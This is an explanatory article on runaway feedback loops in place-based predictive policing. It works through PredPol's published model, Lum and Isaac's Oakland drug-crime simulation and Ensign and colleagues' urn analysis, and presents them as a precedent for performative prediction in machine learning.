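# Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing as a Precedent for Performative Prediction

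## How patrol-prediction software works and what police records measure

Predictive policing uses statistical analysis to pick out places, times or people for police attention before a crime occurs. A July 2026 review by the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, broadly divides it into person-based systems, which score individuals, and place-based systems, which forecast where crime will happen. Police use place-based software to send patrols to small areas, and what officers see and record there can go back into the software as data, so one forecast helps produce the evidence for the next. This is an example of what machine-learning researchers call performative prediction, in which deploying a model changes the distribution of the data it predicts.

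Suppose a police department uses such software to forecast drug offences, and two blocks, A and B, have the same amount of dealing. In the past week, officers happened to make two arrests in A and none in B. Early on Monday, the software scores every block from the arrest records and ranks A near the top, but not B. The day shift gets a map with A marked on it, and two officers drive there between calls. That afternoon they see a sale and arrest the seller. Someone also makes a sale in B, but no officer is there to record it. Early on Tuesday, the software refits its model, a step called retraining, on records that now show three recent arrests in A and none in B. Block A goes back on the map with a higher score.

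This is a feedback loop, in which a model's output changes its future training data. It doesn't require prejudiced officers or false reports. Every arrest in the example was genuine, but the comparison between A and B was wrong. Not every feedback loop keeps growing. If Monday's officers had seen nothing, A's score would have fallen slightly. In the worse case, called runaway feedback, the estimates keep moving further from the true rates.

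### PredPol's published model

Most simulations of this loop use the algorithm of PredPol, a commercial product whose founders, unusually, published their method. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes both the mathematics and how the output reached patrol officers in Los Angeles. Two of its authors co-founded PredPol, and three more sat on the company's advisory board.

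The model comes from seismology. An earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks nearby for a while, and criminologists see a similar "near-repeat" pattern in crimes such as burglary. PredPol's version divides the city into a grid and gives each cell a rate:

$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_n^i < t} \theta\,\omega\,e^{-\omega(t - t_n^i)}$$

Here $\lambda_n(t)$ is the predicted rate of incidents in cell $n$ at the present time $t$, say per day. The software estimates the cell's background rate, $\mu_n$, from the past 365 days of records. The sum runs over all earlier recorded incidents in the cell. Incident $i$, which happened at time $t_n^i$, adds a boost that starts at $\theta\omega$ and decays exponentially with the incident's age, $t - t_n^i$. A larger $\omega$ means a faster decay. The boost adds up to $\theta$ over all future time, and $\theta$ is therefore the average number of follow-on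 incidents that a single incident triggers. If $\theta$ is below 1, each chain of follow-on incidents eventually dies out.

Some invented numbers illustrate the size of the effect. Blocks A and B have the same background rate of 0.02 incidents a day, or about seven a year. With $\theta$ = 0.2 and $\omega$ = 0.1 per day, each boost starts at 0.02 and halves in about a week. At Monday's run, A's two arrests are one day and five days old and contribute 0.018 and 0.012, so A scores 0.050 and B scores 0.020. By Tuesday's run, those boosts have shrunk to 0.016 and 0.011, but Monday's arrest, now twelve hours old, adds 0.019, so A scores 0.066. Without that arrest, A would have scored 0.047.

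The calculation holds the background rate fixed, but the real software re-estimates $\mu$, $\theta$ and $\omega$ each night by expectation-maximization, which alternates between two steps. It first estimates the probability that each incident was a follow-on of some earlier one and the probability that it belonged to the background. It then refits the three parameters to those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. An incident's direct contribution to the background rate is its probability of being a background event, divided by the length of the window. Monday's arrest can therefore raise the predicted rate in two ways. It can add a boost that fades within weeks, and it can add up to 1/365, about 0.0027 incidents a day, to the background rate until the arrest drops out of the window a year later.

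The formula has no term for patrols. Two cells with identical incident histories get identical scores, even if officers spent forty hours in one and never entered the other. Mohler and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They note that police intervention can cut a chain of crimes short and that the model does not account for it, and at the end of the article they suggest adding patrol times and locations to future versions.

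### From the ranking to the patrol car

The grid cells in the trials measured 150 by 150 metres, about one city block and roughly the size of the commercial product's 500-by-500-foot boxes. In Los Angeles, police computers sent new crime reports (date, time, type and address) to the company's servers every hour. The software ranked the cells at 4 a.m., and commanders printed a map of the top 20 for each shift and handed it out at roll call. Supervisors asked officers to use their spare time to "get in the box" and left the tactics to them. The average visit lasted about 20 minutes. Twenty boxes covered between 0.4 and 1.3 percent of the land area in the three Los Angeles divisions that took part.

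The software's boxes moved little. In the Southwest division, 97 percent of one day's boxes appeared again the next day and 62 percent were still on the map a month later, compared with 27 and 3 percent of the boxes a human analyst chose. Crime clusters in the same places for long periods, so this stability alone does not prove a feedback loop. But officers who follow the map return repeatedly to the same few blocks, and a feedback loop requires those repeated visits.

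Officers may not follow the map. The Markup, a news site that investigated PredPol in 2021, cites the Los Angeles police inspector general's finding that officers spent less than a minute at most predicted locations and more than an hour at some. Police in West Springfield, Massachusetts, told the site that they had never shared the predictions with individual officers. In a department like that, the feedback loop is broken at the second step.

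### Discovered and reported incidents

The software's only evidence about crime is the police database, which is neither a full count of offences nor a random sample of them. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), whose simulation of drug policing in Oakland made the feedback problem widely known, gives two main reasons. Police are more likely to record offences in places they patrol heavily, because officers are there to see them. Residents also differ in how much they trust the police and how much policing they want, which affects how often they call. Lum and Isaac say that nobody knows how the two biases balance out, and that the balance probably varies with the type of crime.

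Police records can be false as well as incomplete. Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) point to Baltimore, where federal investigators looked into systemic data manipulation, falsified reports and planted evidence. Software trained on such records cannot distinguish false reports from true ones.

For the feedback loop, the important question about a record is who caused it to exist. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, draw the distinction that later work relies on. A discovered incident is an offence that enters the records because an officer was present to observe it. A reported incident enters because a victim or witness told the police. In their notation, officers who visit area A discover incidents at a rate $d_A$, residents report them at a rate $r_A$, and the weights $w_d$ and $w_r$, which sum to 1, fix how much each kind counts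 in the data. On a day with a patrol, area A adds

$$w_d\,d_A + w_r\,r_A$$

to the records. On a day without one it adds only $w_r\,r_A$. The difference, $w_d\,d_A$, exists only because the software sent somebody, and this is the part of the data that carries the loop directly. A burglary victim in block B phones the police whether or not B was on that morning's map.

Patrols can still affect reported incidents, but more slowly and indirectly. If heavy patrolling makes residents trust the police less, they may call less often. If patrols deter thieves, as Mohler and colleagues report for Los Angeles, reports fall where officers go, which lowers the next forecast instead of raising it. Neither effect works like the simple loop in the drug example, in which a visit creates the record that justifies another visit.

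PredPol's defence rests on this distinction, though the company did not use these terms. Brian MacDonald, its chief executive, told The Markup that if some areas received more boxes, it was because people there reported crimes at a higher rate. He added that the company tells departments to leave out offences without a clear victim, where officers have discretion, such as drug offences. For burglary and car theft this is a fair answer, at least to the charge that patrols generate their own evidence. But departments choose what data to enter, and some ignored the advice. In Piscataway, New Jersey, the software issued nearly 9,600 predictions for drug-related offences. In the police reports that The Markup obtained, arrests inside predicted areas mostly followed calls from the public in some neighbourhoods, while in others many began when an officer on patrol stopped someone without any prior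 report. The possible strength of a feedback loop depends on that mix, and most departments refused to release the data needed to measure it.

### An older version of the worry

The circularity troubled legal scholars before any of this software was on sale. Bernard Harcourt, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, devoted a chapter of his book *Against Prediction* (2007) to what he called *The Ratchet Effect*. He was writing about the profiling of groups of people rather than city blocks. Diggit Magazine quotes his description of the effect as a "disproportionality that grows over time" between a group's share of offending and its share of those whom the police catch and the courts punish. In a simple case, two groups are equal in size, one commits 60 percent of the offences, and each year the police divide their searches in proportion to the previous year's arrests. If the police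 search both groups equally in the first year, 60 percent of arrests come from that group. In the second year it receives 60 percent of the searches and accounts for 69 percent of the arrests, and in the third year 77 percent, though its share of offending has not changed. An economist's reply, *Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective* (2018), objects that the argument assumes zero deterrence. If members of the searched group respond by offending less, the disproportion need not keep growing. The objection is reasonable, but its importance depends on how strongly offending responds to policing, and the statistician Cosma Shalizi remarked in his review of the book, *Harcourt contra divinationem*, that nobody knows that figure.

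### From PredPol's launch to 2026

PredPol grew out of work by the Los Angeles police and the University of California, Los Angeles, around 2010, and went on sale in 2011. According to the R Street Institute, it became the most widely used predictive policing software in the United States. Much of what outsiders know about its use comes from millions of predictions that Gizmodo reporters found on an unprotected server. The Markup compared the predictions for 38 American police agencies, covering 2018 to early 2021, with census data. In most of these jurisdictions, the most-targeted neighbourhoods had a larger share of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. A feedback loop could produce this pattern, but so could software that merely copies an existing pattern of crime reports or arrests.

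By then customers were leaving. The Los Angeles police dropped the product in 2020, after their inspector general found too little data to show that it reduced crime. That same year Santa Cruz, the company's home city, became the first U.S. city to ban predictive policing. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. Of the 13 agencies that answered The Markup's questions that year, 11 had stopped using the software. They complained more about its usefulness than about bias. Piscataway's police chief called it "a useless tool", and a West Springfield sergeant saw no point in paying to hear about a shoplifting problem the department already knew about. SoundThinking, which makes the ShotSpotter gunshot detectors, bought what remained of the business. The digital-rights group EFF noted that SoundThinking had already bought the rival product HunchLab in 2018.

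Place-based prediction has outlived Geolitica, mostly as one function among many. The R Street Institute reports that standalone tools have largely receded. SoundThinking, which absorbed Geolitica's clients, now sells prediction within a wider suite, and police "real-time crime centers" combine forecasts about places with inferences about people. A separate method, risk terrain modeling, scores places by physical features such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings, so it can flag a location before anyone has recorded a crime there. Watford (2026), in *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind*, counts predictive models among the tools that departments have used for years and finds that the newest growth is in software that sorts body-camera footage, jail calls and case files. Legislators have worried more about forecasts of people than of places. Since February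 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict criminal behaviour by profiling individuals, but the ban does not cover software that ranks city blocks by their past incidents.

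## The Oakland simulation of 2016

*To predict and serve?*, by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, appeared in October 2016 in *Significance*, a statistics magazine for general readers. Lum was then lead statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit in San Francisco, and Isaac was a doctoral student in political science at Michigan State University. They ran two experiments on drug crime in Oakland, California. In one, they replayed 2011 to see where PredPol's algorithm would have sent the police. The article's figures on race come from this replay, which contains no feedback. In the other, they added crimes to the records wherever the algorithm sent a patrol, so that each prediction affected the data used for the next.

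### Two maps of drug crime

Lum and Isaac chose drug crime because they needed an estimate of crime that did not come from the police, and people report their drug use in health surveys. A second source to compare with police records is much harder to find for burglary or assault.

The estimate of drug use in Oakland combined the federal 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health with a synthetic population, a computer-generated list of residents that matches census data on who lives where. The survey gives the rate of drug use in each demographic group, and the synthetic population gives the number of people from each group in every 150-by-150-metre cell. If 20 percent of a group reported recent use and 50 of its members lived in a cell, the group would add ten users to that cell's total. Isaac's doctoral dissertation, *Human in the Loop* (2018), reprints the resulting map, which shows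 estimated drug users all over the city, with more of them along International Boulevard, a main thoroughfare. The estimated rate of use barely varies, so the differences between cells mostly reflect how many people live in them.

The map of police records for 2010 looks very different, with drug arrests clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where most residents are nonwhite and have low incomes. Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016) reports about 200 times more drug arrests in these areas than in other neighborhoods. "Arrests" is a slight simplification. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum explains that the data, taken from a public copy of the Oakland police department's crime reports, include drug incidents that did not end in an arrest or citation.

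Ensign and colleagues, who later reused the data, give figures for individual regions. The region with the most recorded incidents had 609 and a randomly chosen one had 7, a ratio of 87 to 1. Estimates of daily drug use in the same two regions were 3.69 and 2.36, a ratio of about 1.6 to 1.

### Replaying 2011 without feedback

For each day of 2011, Lum and Isaac fitted PredPol's published algorithm to the previous six months of police records and flagged the cells with the highest predicted rates. They then added the police's actual records for that day before moving to the next. They assumed that extra patrols in the flagged cells would not lead to extra arrests. Oakland had never used the software, so its maps could not have affected the 2011 records.

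Lum writes in HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* that the algorithm sent patrols almost exclusively to lower-income, minority neighborhoods. Estimated drug use was about the same in every group, but the algorithm would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate.

The algorithm inherited its bias from police records, which had captured drug crime unevenly before 2011. It also amplified that unevenness within a single day, without any feedback loop, because ranking turns small differences in recorded crime into all-or-nothing differences in patrols. If the map has room for twenty cells, the twenty-first gets no patrol, even if it had only one incident fewer than the twentieth.

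An ordinary accuracy test could easily have missed the problem. PredPol's algorithm predicts what will enter the police database, and much the same policing habits produced the entries for 2010 and 2011. A developer who checked the forecasts against the 2011 entries might have concluded that the algorithm was fairly accurate.

Lum writes in the FAQ that any reasonable machine-learning model would have made predictions very similar to PredPol's from the same data. The racial pattern, however, may be particular to Oakland. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) reports that simulations of Baltimore did not support the assumption that the bias falls specifically on Black neighborhoods.

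### Feeding extra crime back into the model

For the feedback experiment, Lum and Isaac raised recorded crime by 20 percent wherever the algorithm sent patrols and included the added crimes when fitting it for the next day. They then plotted the ratio of the predicted crime rate in targeted cells to the predicted rate in the others. With the extra crimes, the ratio rose above its level in the unaltered replay. They concluded that feedback makes the algorithm "increasingly confident" that most crime is in the targeted cells. According to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, the algorithm became "orders of magnitude" more confident, but that phrase is the reporter's. In his dissertation, Isaac describes only a significant increase.

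Targeted cells are by definition the ones with the highest predictions, so the ratio is above 1 even without feedback. Only the difference from the unaltered replay measures the feedback loop. A higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean more patrols. P. Jeffrey Brantingham, a co-founder of PredPol, points out that raising the predicted risk of a location that is already on the map every day cannot put it there more often (Brantingham, in *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing*). In the busiest parts of West Oakland, predicted risk might have risen sharply without adding any patrols. Feedback would matter more for cells near the cutoff, where a few additional incidents can decide which one gets the patrol.

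### How far a 20 percent uplift can go

"Increasingly confident" could describe growth without limit or growth that levels off. Some simple arithmetic settles which one it is. Suppose that a cell has $r$ incidents a day in the original records, and that over the six-month training window it was on the map for a share $s$ of the days. With a 20 percent uplift on those days, its average recorded rate is

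$$r\,(1 + 0.2\,s)$$

PredPol's predictions roughly follow this average. More recorded incidents raise the background rate and add short-lived boosts, but together these only come to about the recorded rate. Since $s$ cannot exceed 1, the prediction cannot stay above $1.2\,r$. A cell that is targeted every day reaches this ceiling after about six months, when every day in the window includes the uplift. If the ratio of predicted rates between targeted and untargeted cells was 10 without feedback, feedback can raise it to at most about 12, apart from ordinary day-to-day variation.

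The loop can still do some harm below the ceiling. Suppose two cells, C and D, compete for the last place on the map. Without extra patrols, C would record 10 incidents in six months and D would record 11, so D should get the place. But if C already has it, the 20 percent uplift from patrols raises its count to 12, and it stays on the map although D has more crime. If D recorded 13 incidents instead, it would eventually replace C. The uplift can therefore keep the wrong cell on the map only when the other cell has up to 20 percent more incidents.

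Isaac's dissertation describes the rule very differently, with "an additional 20% chance" each day that police discover additional crimes in a targeted cell. If that means one extra incident each time, a cell on the map every day gains about 36 incidents in six months, however few it recorded before. C's count would go from 10 to 46, and D could displace it only by recording more than 46. An early mistake would then be nearly permanent in most of the city. The cell's daily count still has a ceiling of $r + 0.2$ incidents, which it again reaches after about six months.

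Growth would be unlimited only if each uplift applied to the previous round's inflated figure. C would then go from 10 to 12 to 14.4, and reach about 62 after ten rounds. Officers would soon have to record more offences than people committed. None of the accounts describes the experiment this way, and in his slides presenting it, Isaac refers to a "slight increase" in the drug crimes that police discover.

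The Oakland experiment shows a feedback loop that enlarges an existing error up to a fixed level, not runaway feedback. One reason is that the simulation keeps adding police reports from 2011 for every part of the city, whether or not the algorithm has sent officers there. This limits how far recorded crime in the targeted cells can exceed recorded crime elsewhere. Ensign and colleagues removed that limit in a model built on the same data, in which an area without a patrol adds nothing to the records.

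Brantingham's simulations give an idea of how visible a 20 percent uplift would be. He generated an artificial series of 620 crimes from PredPol's equation, added up to 20 percent more at times chosen uniformly at random, and fitted the model again. The estimated background rate rose, but when he added less than 5 percent, the change was hard to tell from the normal variation between series. Above that level he saw "greater cause for concern". In a real loop, the extra crimes would come in the periods when a cell was on the map, and Brantingham accepts that clustered additions might have quite different effects.

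### PredPol's response and the authors' replies

In 2016, as it did later, PredPol defended itself by pointing to the discretion that officers have over drug offences. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, told Mic that the company did not predict drug offences. He also told Oakland North that PredPol uses reports of crimes such as break-ins, robberies and assaults, which he considers more objective than arrest records. Lum and Isaac answered that their data also included reports without an arrest, and that they had chosen drugs to allow comparison with the health survey. They said their argument applied to any model that learns from police records without correcting for how police collect them.

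Lum and Isaac also doubted that the industry would avoid predicting drug crime. Isaac cites emails from 2012 and 2013 in which a PredPol lobbyist told the San Francisco police that the offences the company predicted included drug crime. In The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race*, Lum and Isaac note that a team led by George Mohler, another of PredPol's co-founders, won prizes in a federal forecasting contest that included street crime, a category that covers drug offences. Besides Piscataway, The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) names Boone County in Indiana, Niles in Illinois and Clovis in California as places that used PredPol to predict drug crimes between 2018 and 2021.

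Even so, MacDonald's objection leaves a gap in the case against PredPol as most departments used it. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) argue that most place-based systems work from crimes that the public reports, so any self-reinforcement leads police towards the places that people call from. Lum replies in the FAQ that these reports are uneven too, which is true, but that is an argument about inherited bias, not feedback. PredPol's founders largely concede the feedback argument for incidents that police discover themselves. In *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing*, Mohler, Raje and colleagues accept that a model of this kind can amplify biased arrests.

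Another objection is that the map of drug users places every user at home, although people also take drugs elsewhere. Lum acknowledges the assumption but thinks it reasonable. She cites research suggesting that most drug use happens indoors, in private homes or at parties and clubs, and adds that about 65 percent of the Oakland incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near a person's home.

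This is a fair defence of the map as an estimate of where people use drugs, but less so as an estimate of what a patrol could find. Officers in a car can't see into a living room, so a block with dealing on the street would produce more arrests than an equally patrolled block with the same number of users behind closed doors. Some of the 200-fold gap may come from this difference in visibility, which the Oakland data cannot separate from the effect of heavier policing. Lum is right, however, that the feedback experiment doesn't depend on the map. It uses only police records and the assumed uplift, so the ratio would rise even if every estimate of drug use were wrong.

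The law professor Andrew Ferguson called the study hypothetical, partly because Oakland did not use PredPol. But Lum and Isaac point out in The Appeal that the city had approved $158,400 over two years for the software. The police department dropped the plan after an internal committee found no credible evidence that the software reduced crime and raised concerns about its effect on minority neighborhoods.

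The weakest part of the feedback experiment is the 20 percent increase, which Lum and Isaac did not measure. In their replies, they argue conditionally that if police find additional crime where the algorithm sends them, the algorithm will send them there more. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, report the standard reply from developers that departments send patrols to hot spots to deter crime. If a patrol cut recorded crime by 20 percent, the same arithmetic would give a floor of $0.8\,r$ instead of a ceiling of $1.2\,r$, and cells would drop off the map sooner than they should.

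In the 11 departments that used PredPol and released arrest records, The Markup found the same arrest rates in predicted areas on days with a prediction as on days without one. That would be consistent with an uplift of zero, but it could also mean that officers ignored the map.

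## Why a model that learns only from its own patrols runs away

The Oakland simulation levelled off partly because 2011 police records for the whole city kept entering the data, wherever the patrols went. Ensign and colleagues studied what happens without those records, in a 2018 paper in the proceedings of the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency. They replaced PredPol's formula with a much simpler model, an urn of coloured balls. Mathematicians have studied such urns for a century, and their theorems give the exact long-run result.

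### The urn

A city has two areas, A and B, and one officer, who patrols one area each day. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded incident in A and a black ball for each one in B. Each morning the department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. For each incident the officer discovers that day, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

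With $n_A$ red and $n_B$ black balls, the chance that the officer goes to A is

$$x = \frac{n_A}{n_A + n_B}$$

The number $x$ is both the model's estimate of A's share of all crime and the share of patrols that A gets. An officer discovers an average of $\lambda_A$ incidents a day when patrolling A and $\lambda_B$ when patrolling B. Ensign and colleagues assume that these averages match the true crime rates and stay the same however often the officer visits. They also assume that a department should patrol in proportion to crime, so the correct value of $x$ is $\lambda_A/(\lambda_A+\lambda_B)$.

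### Equal crime rates

Suppose the officer discovers one incident on 10 percent of days, whichever area they patrol. The correct split is then 50-50. Days without a discovery change nothing and can be ignored. Each discovery adds one ball of the colour drawn, as in the original Pólya urn. According to *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation* (Renlund, 2010), Eggenberger and Pólya introduced this urn in 1923 as a simple model of a contagious disease, in which each infected patient makes the next more likely to be infected.

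If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the first discovery is equally likely to be in A or B. If it is in A, the urn then has two red balls and one black, and the next discovery is in A with probability 2/3. The chance that the first two discoveries are both in A is therefore 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The chance that both are in B is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one in each. After any number of discoveries, every possible split between A and B is equally likely. In the long run, A's share of patrols could settle anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, with all values equally likely.

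For other starting records, the long-run share is a random draw from a Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and here has the starting counts, $n_A$ and $n_B$, as its two parameters. The share can settle anywhere in that range because nothing pulls it towards 50 percent. If the urn holds $n$ balls and a share $x$ of them are red, the next discovery adds a red ball with probability $x$, so the average share afterwards is $(nx + x)/(n+1) = x$. Each new ball is also a smaller fraction of the urn than the one before, so the share moves less and less and settles at a value determined largely by the early draws.

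With six red balls and four black at the start, the long-run share averages 60 percent, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. In about one run in four, B ends up with most of the patrols. With 600 red and 400 black, the standard deviation is only 1.5 points. A department with long records would keep roughly its old 60-40 split indefinitely, even though the two areas have the same amount of crime. More data would not correct the split, although this isn't runaway feedback in the strict sense, because the share settles.

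The exact Beta result requires each discovery to add the same number of balls. *Asymptotics in response-adaptive designs generated by a two-color, randomly reinforced urn* (May and Flournoy, 2009) allows the number to vary at random. It shows that if the average number is the same for both areas, each area's long-run share of patrols still lies strictly between 0 and 100 percent.

### A small difference in crime

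Suppose the officer discovers an incident on 11 percent of days in A and 10 percent in B. The correct share for A is 11/21, or 52.4 percent, but the share of patrols that the urn sends to A approaches 100 percent in the long run.

On average, the red fraction of the new balls is

$$\frac{x\,\lambda_A}{x\,\lambda_A + (1-x)\,\lambda_B}$$

If the urn starts at 50 percent red, 52.4 percent of the new balls are red, and the urn's red share begins to rise towards 52.4 percent, the correct figure. But when it gets there, 54.8 percent of the new balls are red, so it keeps rising. A's higher crime rate counts twice, because the officer finds more crime per visit in A and also visits A more often. The proportion of red is always higher among the new balls than in the urn, so the share rises until almost all the balls are red.

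Ensign and colleagues rely on a theorem that Renlund proves with a "drift function", which gives the average direction in which the share moves. For this urn it is

$$f(x) = (\lambda_A - \lambda_B)\,x\,(1-x)$$

The drift is zero only at $x=0$ and $x=1$, so by the theorem the share must converge to one of these. When A has more crime, the drift is positive everywhere in between, which pushes the share away from 0 and towards 1, so the limit is 1. Renlund's version adds a fixed number of balls for each colour. May and Flournoy give the same limit for random numbers of balls, which fits patrols better.

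The starting counts don't affect this result. If A began with 7 balls and B with 609, A would still end up with all the patrols. This differs from the usual description of the feedback loop, in which an early mistake becomes permanent. Ensign and colleagues write in their abstract that police go back to the same neighborhoods "regardless of the true crime rate", but in the long run of their own model, the true rates determine which area gets the patrols, though not how many it gets.

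### How slowly the share moves

Ensign and colleagues prove where the share ends up, but the limit hides how long it takes. A rough answer comes from the average growth of the two counts, a calculation that is not in their paper. In one day, A's count grows on average by $\lambda_A\,n_A/(n_A+n_B)$ balls, and B's by $\lambda_B\,n_B/(n_A+n_B)$. In percentage terms, A's count therefore always grows $\lambda_A/\lambda_B$ times as fast as B's. If $a$ and $b$ are the starting counts, it follows that

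$$\frac{n_A}{a} \approx \left(\frac{n_B}{b}\right)^{\lambda_A/\lambda_B}$$

May and Flournoy prove that actual runs follow the same power law in the long run, multiplied by a constant that depends on luck.

When the rates are 11 percent and 10 percent, the exponent is only 1.1. If each area starts with 100 recorded incidents, B's count has to grow by a factor of $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, for A's share to reach 60 percent. That takes around 134,000 patrols, or nearly 370 years at one a day. For A's share to reach 90 percent, B's count has to grow by a factor of $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, which takes about 32 trillion patrols. Even if each area starts with a single incident, reaching 90 percent still takes 320 billion patrols. Late in the process, halving B's share takes about 2,000 times as many patrols as the department has made up to that point.

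A larger difference in crime rates speeds up the runaway. If the rates are 20 and 10 percent and each area again starts with 100 incidents, A reaches 90 percent after about 48,000 patrols. At 50 patrols a day, that would take less than three years.

The most striking example, in which a one-point difference in crime leads to a 100 percent difference in patrols, matters least in practice. When two areas have similar crime rates, the starting records and luck determine how patrols are split over any period a police department would care about, much as they do when the rates are equal.

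### Counting incidents without counting visits

The urn misallocates patrols even though the department has enough information to allocate them correctly. May and Flournoy show that the officer keeps returning to both areas, however rarely to one of them, and that the average number of successes per visit converges to the true rate in each. Suppose 1,000 visits to A turn up 110 incidents and 200 visits to B turn up 20. The urn allocates patrols in proportion to these counts, so A gets 85 percent. Dividing each count by the number of visits gives 11 and 10 percent, the true rates.

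PredPol's formula also doesn't adjust for how likely police were to patrol each area. Ensign and colleagues propose correcting this by giving less weight to incidents from areas where a patrol was already likely.

*Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems* (Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues, 2018) describes an algorithm that also learns only from arrests its own deployments produce, but takes into account how many officers it sent to each district. If a district has fewer arrests than officers, the arrest count is the true number of offenders that day. If every officer makes an arrest, there were at least that many offenders. When daily crime follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events, the algorithm converges to the best allocation that meets the paper's fairness condition. Learning only from its own patrols is therefore not enough to make a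 model run away, and the urn does so because it treats a count of discoveries as a measure of crime.

The algorithm needs the assumption about the distribution. Elzayn and colleagues prove that without one, an algorithm guaranteed to find a fair allocation must at some point send vast numbers of officers to each district in turn.

### Adding reported incidents

The third version of the urn adds reported incidents, which come in from both areas every day regardless of where the officer goes. As before, $w_d$ and $w_r$ are the weights of discovered and reported incidents, and $d$ and $r$ are an area's discovery and reporting rates. On average, a day with the officer in A adds $w_d\,d_A + w_r\,r_A$ red balls and $w_r\,r_B$ black balls, and a day with the officer in B adds $w_r\,r_A$ red balls and $w_d\,d_B + w_r\,r_B$ black balls.

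The share settles when the new balls have the same proportion of red as the urn:

$$x = \frac{w_d\,d_A\,x + w_r\,r_A}{w_d\,d_A\,x + w_d\,d_B\,(1-x) + w_r\,(r_A + r_B)}$$

Multiplying out and rearranging gives Renlund's drift function, set to zero:

$$w_d\,(d_A - d_B)\,x\,(1-x) + w_r\,\big(r_A - (r_A + r_B)\,x\big) = 0$$

The first term is the runaway drift from before. The second pulls the share towards $r_A/(r_A+r_B)$, A's share of the reports. If the two areas have equal crime and residents report it equally, the first term vanishes, and any positive weight on reports eventually brings the share to the correct value of 50 percent, whatever the starting records.

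If crime differs, an error remains. For two regions of Oakland, the estimates of daily drug use are 3.69 and 2.82. Ensign and colleagues use these as the crime rates, and here they serve as both the discovery and the reporting rates. With equal weights, the equation becomes

$$0.87\,x^2 + 5.64\,x - 3.69 = 0$$

The equation has two solutions, 0.599 and −7.08, but only the first can be a share of patrols. This solution is stable because the drift is positive at $x=0$ and negative at $x=1$, so it pushes the share towards 0.599 from both sides. The region with more drug use therefore gets 59.9 percent of patrols. Its correct share is 3.69/6.51, or 56.7 percent, and it would get 100 percent if the model learned only from discovered incidents.

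An error of about three percentage points is small, but the error grows as discovered incidents get more weight. The share settles at 77.6 percent when they have 90 percent of the weight, and at 96.9 percent when they have 99 percent. Ensign and colleagues conclude that reports can weaken runaway feedback but cannot entirely remove it. In this version, though, the error has a fixed size for given weights, and a department that relies mostly on calls from the public would hardly notice it.

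Errors in the reports could matter more. Suppose residents of the second region report crime only half as often as the amount of crime there would suggest. With equal weights, the first region's share then settles at 75.5 percent. Reports alone, without feedback, would put it at 72.4 percent. Unequal reporting would therefore cause most of the error, and the loop would add only about three points.

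### Simulations with Oakland's figures

Ensign and colleagues tested the urn on the Oakland data from Lum and Isaac's study. They chose the region with the most recorded drug incidents (609), the runner-up (379) and a random region (7). They used these incident counts as the starting counts and each region's estimated drug use as its crime rate. They paired the top region with each of the other two and ran the simulation 1,000 times. They also removed 1 percent of the balls each day, so that old incidents gradually dropped out of the records.

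The uncorrected urn sends too many patrols to the top region. When the other region is the random one, the top region's share of patrols starts at 609/616, or 98.9 percent. The correct share is 61.0 percent, and nothing in the model pulls the share down. When the other region is the runner-up, the top region's share starts at 61.6 percent, only five points too high, but then drifts higher.

Removing balls every day makes the runaway much faster. Without removal, the average growth of the counts implies that the top region would need about 770 years to reach 90 percent against the runner-up. With removal, the same kind of calculation gives about 76 percent after one year and 90 percent after a little over two. This is because the urn shrinks to around 350 balls and stays there, so each day's discoveries keep making up about 1 percent of it instead of a shrinking fraction.

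Removing balls also changes the result for areas with equal crime. The average share still does not change, but new balls no longer make up a shrinking fraction of the urn, so the share keeps moving until it reaches 0 or 100 percent. One area eventually gets every patrol, and the chance that it is A equals A's share of the starting records. At 1 percent a day, this would typically take decades. Commercial software also discards old data. PredPol estimates its background rates from the last 365 days, so the urn with removal models it more closely, and the figures in the trillions are an extreme case.

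Ensign and colleagues then replaced the urn with PredPol's published algorithm and ran 300 simulations of one year each. The uncorrected algorithm also kept sending officers to the region with more recorded crime more often than its true rate justified. The theorems cover only the urn, so PredPol's boosts and nightly re-estimation of parameters could have damped the loop, but in the simulation they did not. The simulation assumes that every visit finds incidents at the estimated rate of drug use, so it shows how the algorithm responds to such data but not whether real patrols would produce them.

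### More areas, rankings and deterrence

The long-run result is much the same with more than two areas. *Asymptotic properties of a multicolored random reinforced urn model* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) studies an urn with any number of colours and several draws at a time. The share of the colour with the highest average reinforcement approaches 100%, and if several colours tie for the highest, they split the urn in random proportions. The shares of the other colours shrink according to the same power law as with two colours. In a city of a thousand blocks, nearly all patrols would therefore eventually go to a single block, unless blocks tie for the highest rate. The proof requires each draw to add at least one ball, and a patrol that finds no crime adds none, but the paper cites an earlier proof for single draws without that condition.

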